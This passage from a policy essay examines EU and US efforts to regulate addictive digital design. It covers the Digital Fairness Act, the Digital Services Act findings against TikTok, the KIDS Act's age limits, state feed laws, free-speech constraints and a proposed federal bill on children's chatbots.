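Domínguez de Olazábal also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made privacy choices so irritating that people blamed the law. The proposal offers some protection against this. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that Article 29 bans interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules. The proposal also treats continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", which brings free services more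 clearly under consumer law.

### Making it easier to leave

Rules that help people switch address weak competition, and the models support them more strongly for search engines and assistants than for feeds. In the example based on Taylor's model, 30% of queries move to a better rival. A rule that raised this share to 70% would make both search engines improve, but one that raised it to only 50% might change nothing.

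For feeds, a stronger rival can make matters worse, as in Banchio and colleagues' example. Rules on switching would therefore work better alongside limits on harmful features.

People who leave a social network lose contact with the friends who stay. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let users take their data elsewhere, but a file of old posts doesn't keep users in touch with those friends. A rule that let people read and answer friends' posts from a rival app would address this more directly.

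### European rules on addictive design

The European Commission is already using the Digital Services Act against addictive design. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide revenue of ByteDance, TikTok's parent. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the fine could exceed $11 billion.

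Further preliminary findings followed in July on protecting minors and in November on "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness or body image. The November findings concern TikTok's duties to assess and reduce such risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

The Digital Fairness Act would apply to many more companies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Commission could enforce it directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The Commission estimates that the whole proposal, which covers more than addictive design, could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time, or about €30 for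 each person in the EU.

Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* that technology companies object that existing law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often already prohibits deceptive design, but says the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. Specific bans are easier to enforce but also easier to design around, which may be why the Commission wants the power to update the lists.

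In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban under-13s from opening social media accounts and allow 13- and 14-year-olds only limited access through a parent's account. Stanciuc reports in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (2026) that the act would cap 13- and 14-year-olds' use at an hour a day. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, such a cap works better if it applies to each platform separately.

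LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* lists the features that very large platforms would have to remove for minors, including infinite scrolling, feeds based on profiling, and notifications during sleeping hours. The rules would also cover AI companions and chatbots. Platforms would have to show that their designs are safe, and independent auditors would check new products. These requirements would give platforms a reason to run the experiments that outsiders cannot.

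The main practical objection concerns age checks. The industry group CCIA Europe warns that large stores of identity data would attract criminals, and consumer advocates worry about privacy. Australia already bars younger teenagers from social media, but its online safety regulator found that they could get around the ban fairly easily. The Commission is developing an age-verification tool meant to protect privacy. Removing addictive features for everyone would avoid age checks, but it would also take those features away from adults who want them.

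### American laws and free speech

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for users under 18 who don't have a parent's consent. These feeds use data about a person to choose posts. Both states also require operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. For users known to be minors, California also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The trials of social media limits suggest that such a reminder will achieve less than a limit the software enforces.

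Free speech law is a more serious obstacle to regulating feeds in the United States than in Europe. In 2024, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected speech, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also protected. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law on feeds, but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Rules on notifications or autoplay are probably easier to defend than rules on which posts a platform may recommend, because they don't depend on what the posts say.

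Belgroun and colleagues cite the legal scholar John Newman, who prefers a tax over creating a legal right to one's own attention because such a right would conflict with advertisers' speech rights. But a tax does not entirely avoid this conflict. In 1983, the US Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

Congress is considering a national law on chatbots, the *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Senator Ed Markey introduced the bill in March, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August, according to his office's *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

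The bill would ban chatbot companies from advertising to users they know are under 18. It would also ban them from letting a chatbot recommend a product if a financial connection with the seller materially affected the recommendation. The second rule covers paid advice inside an answer, which users can easily miss.

An advertising ban removes a company's incentive to prolong a child's conversation to show more ads. But the company would still gain if the child formed a habit and later paid for a subscription. The bill therefore also bans rewards for frequent use, most notifications, unprompted messages, and signals that imitate a human, such as typing bubbles.

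Some of these limits could make a chatbot less useful. The bill also prohibits "any form of solicitation of engagement", which could cover questions that help the chatbot give a better answer as well as those meant only to prolong the chat. Another provision stops the chatbot from using a minor's personal data from earlier sessions, and a session ends after 12 hours without a message or three days in total. Parents could extend this to at most 30 days. The limit makes it harder for a companion chatbot to build attachment, but it would also prevent a maths tutoring chatbot from using information about what a pupil found difficult last month.

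The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the rules. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that the committee removed individuals' right to sue. The rules apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, or when the circumstances make this clear. That reduces the need for age checks but gives companies a reason not to look closely at who is using their chatbots.
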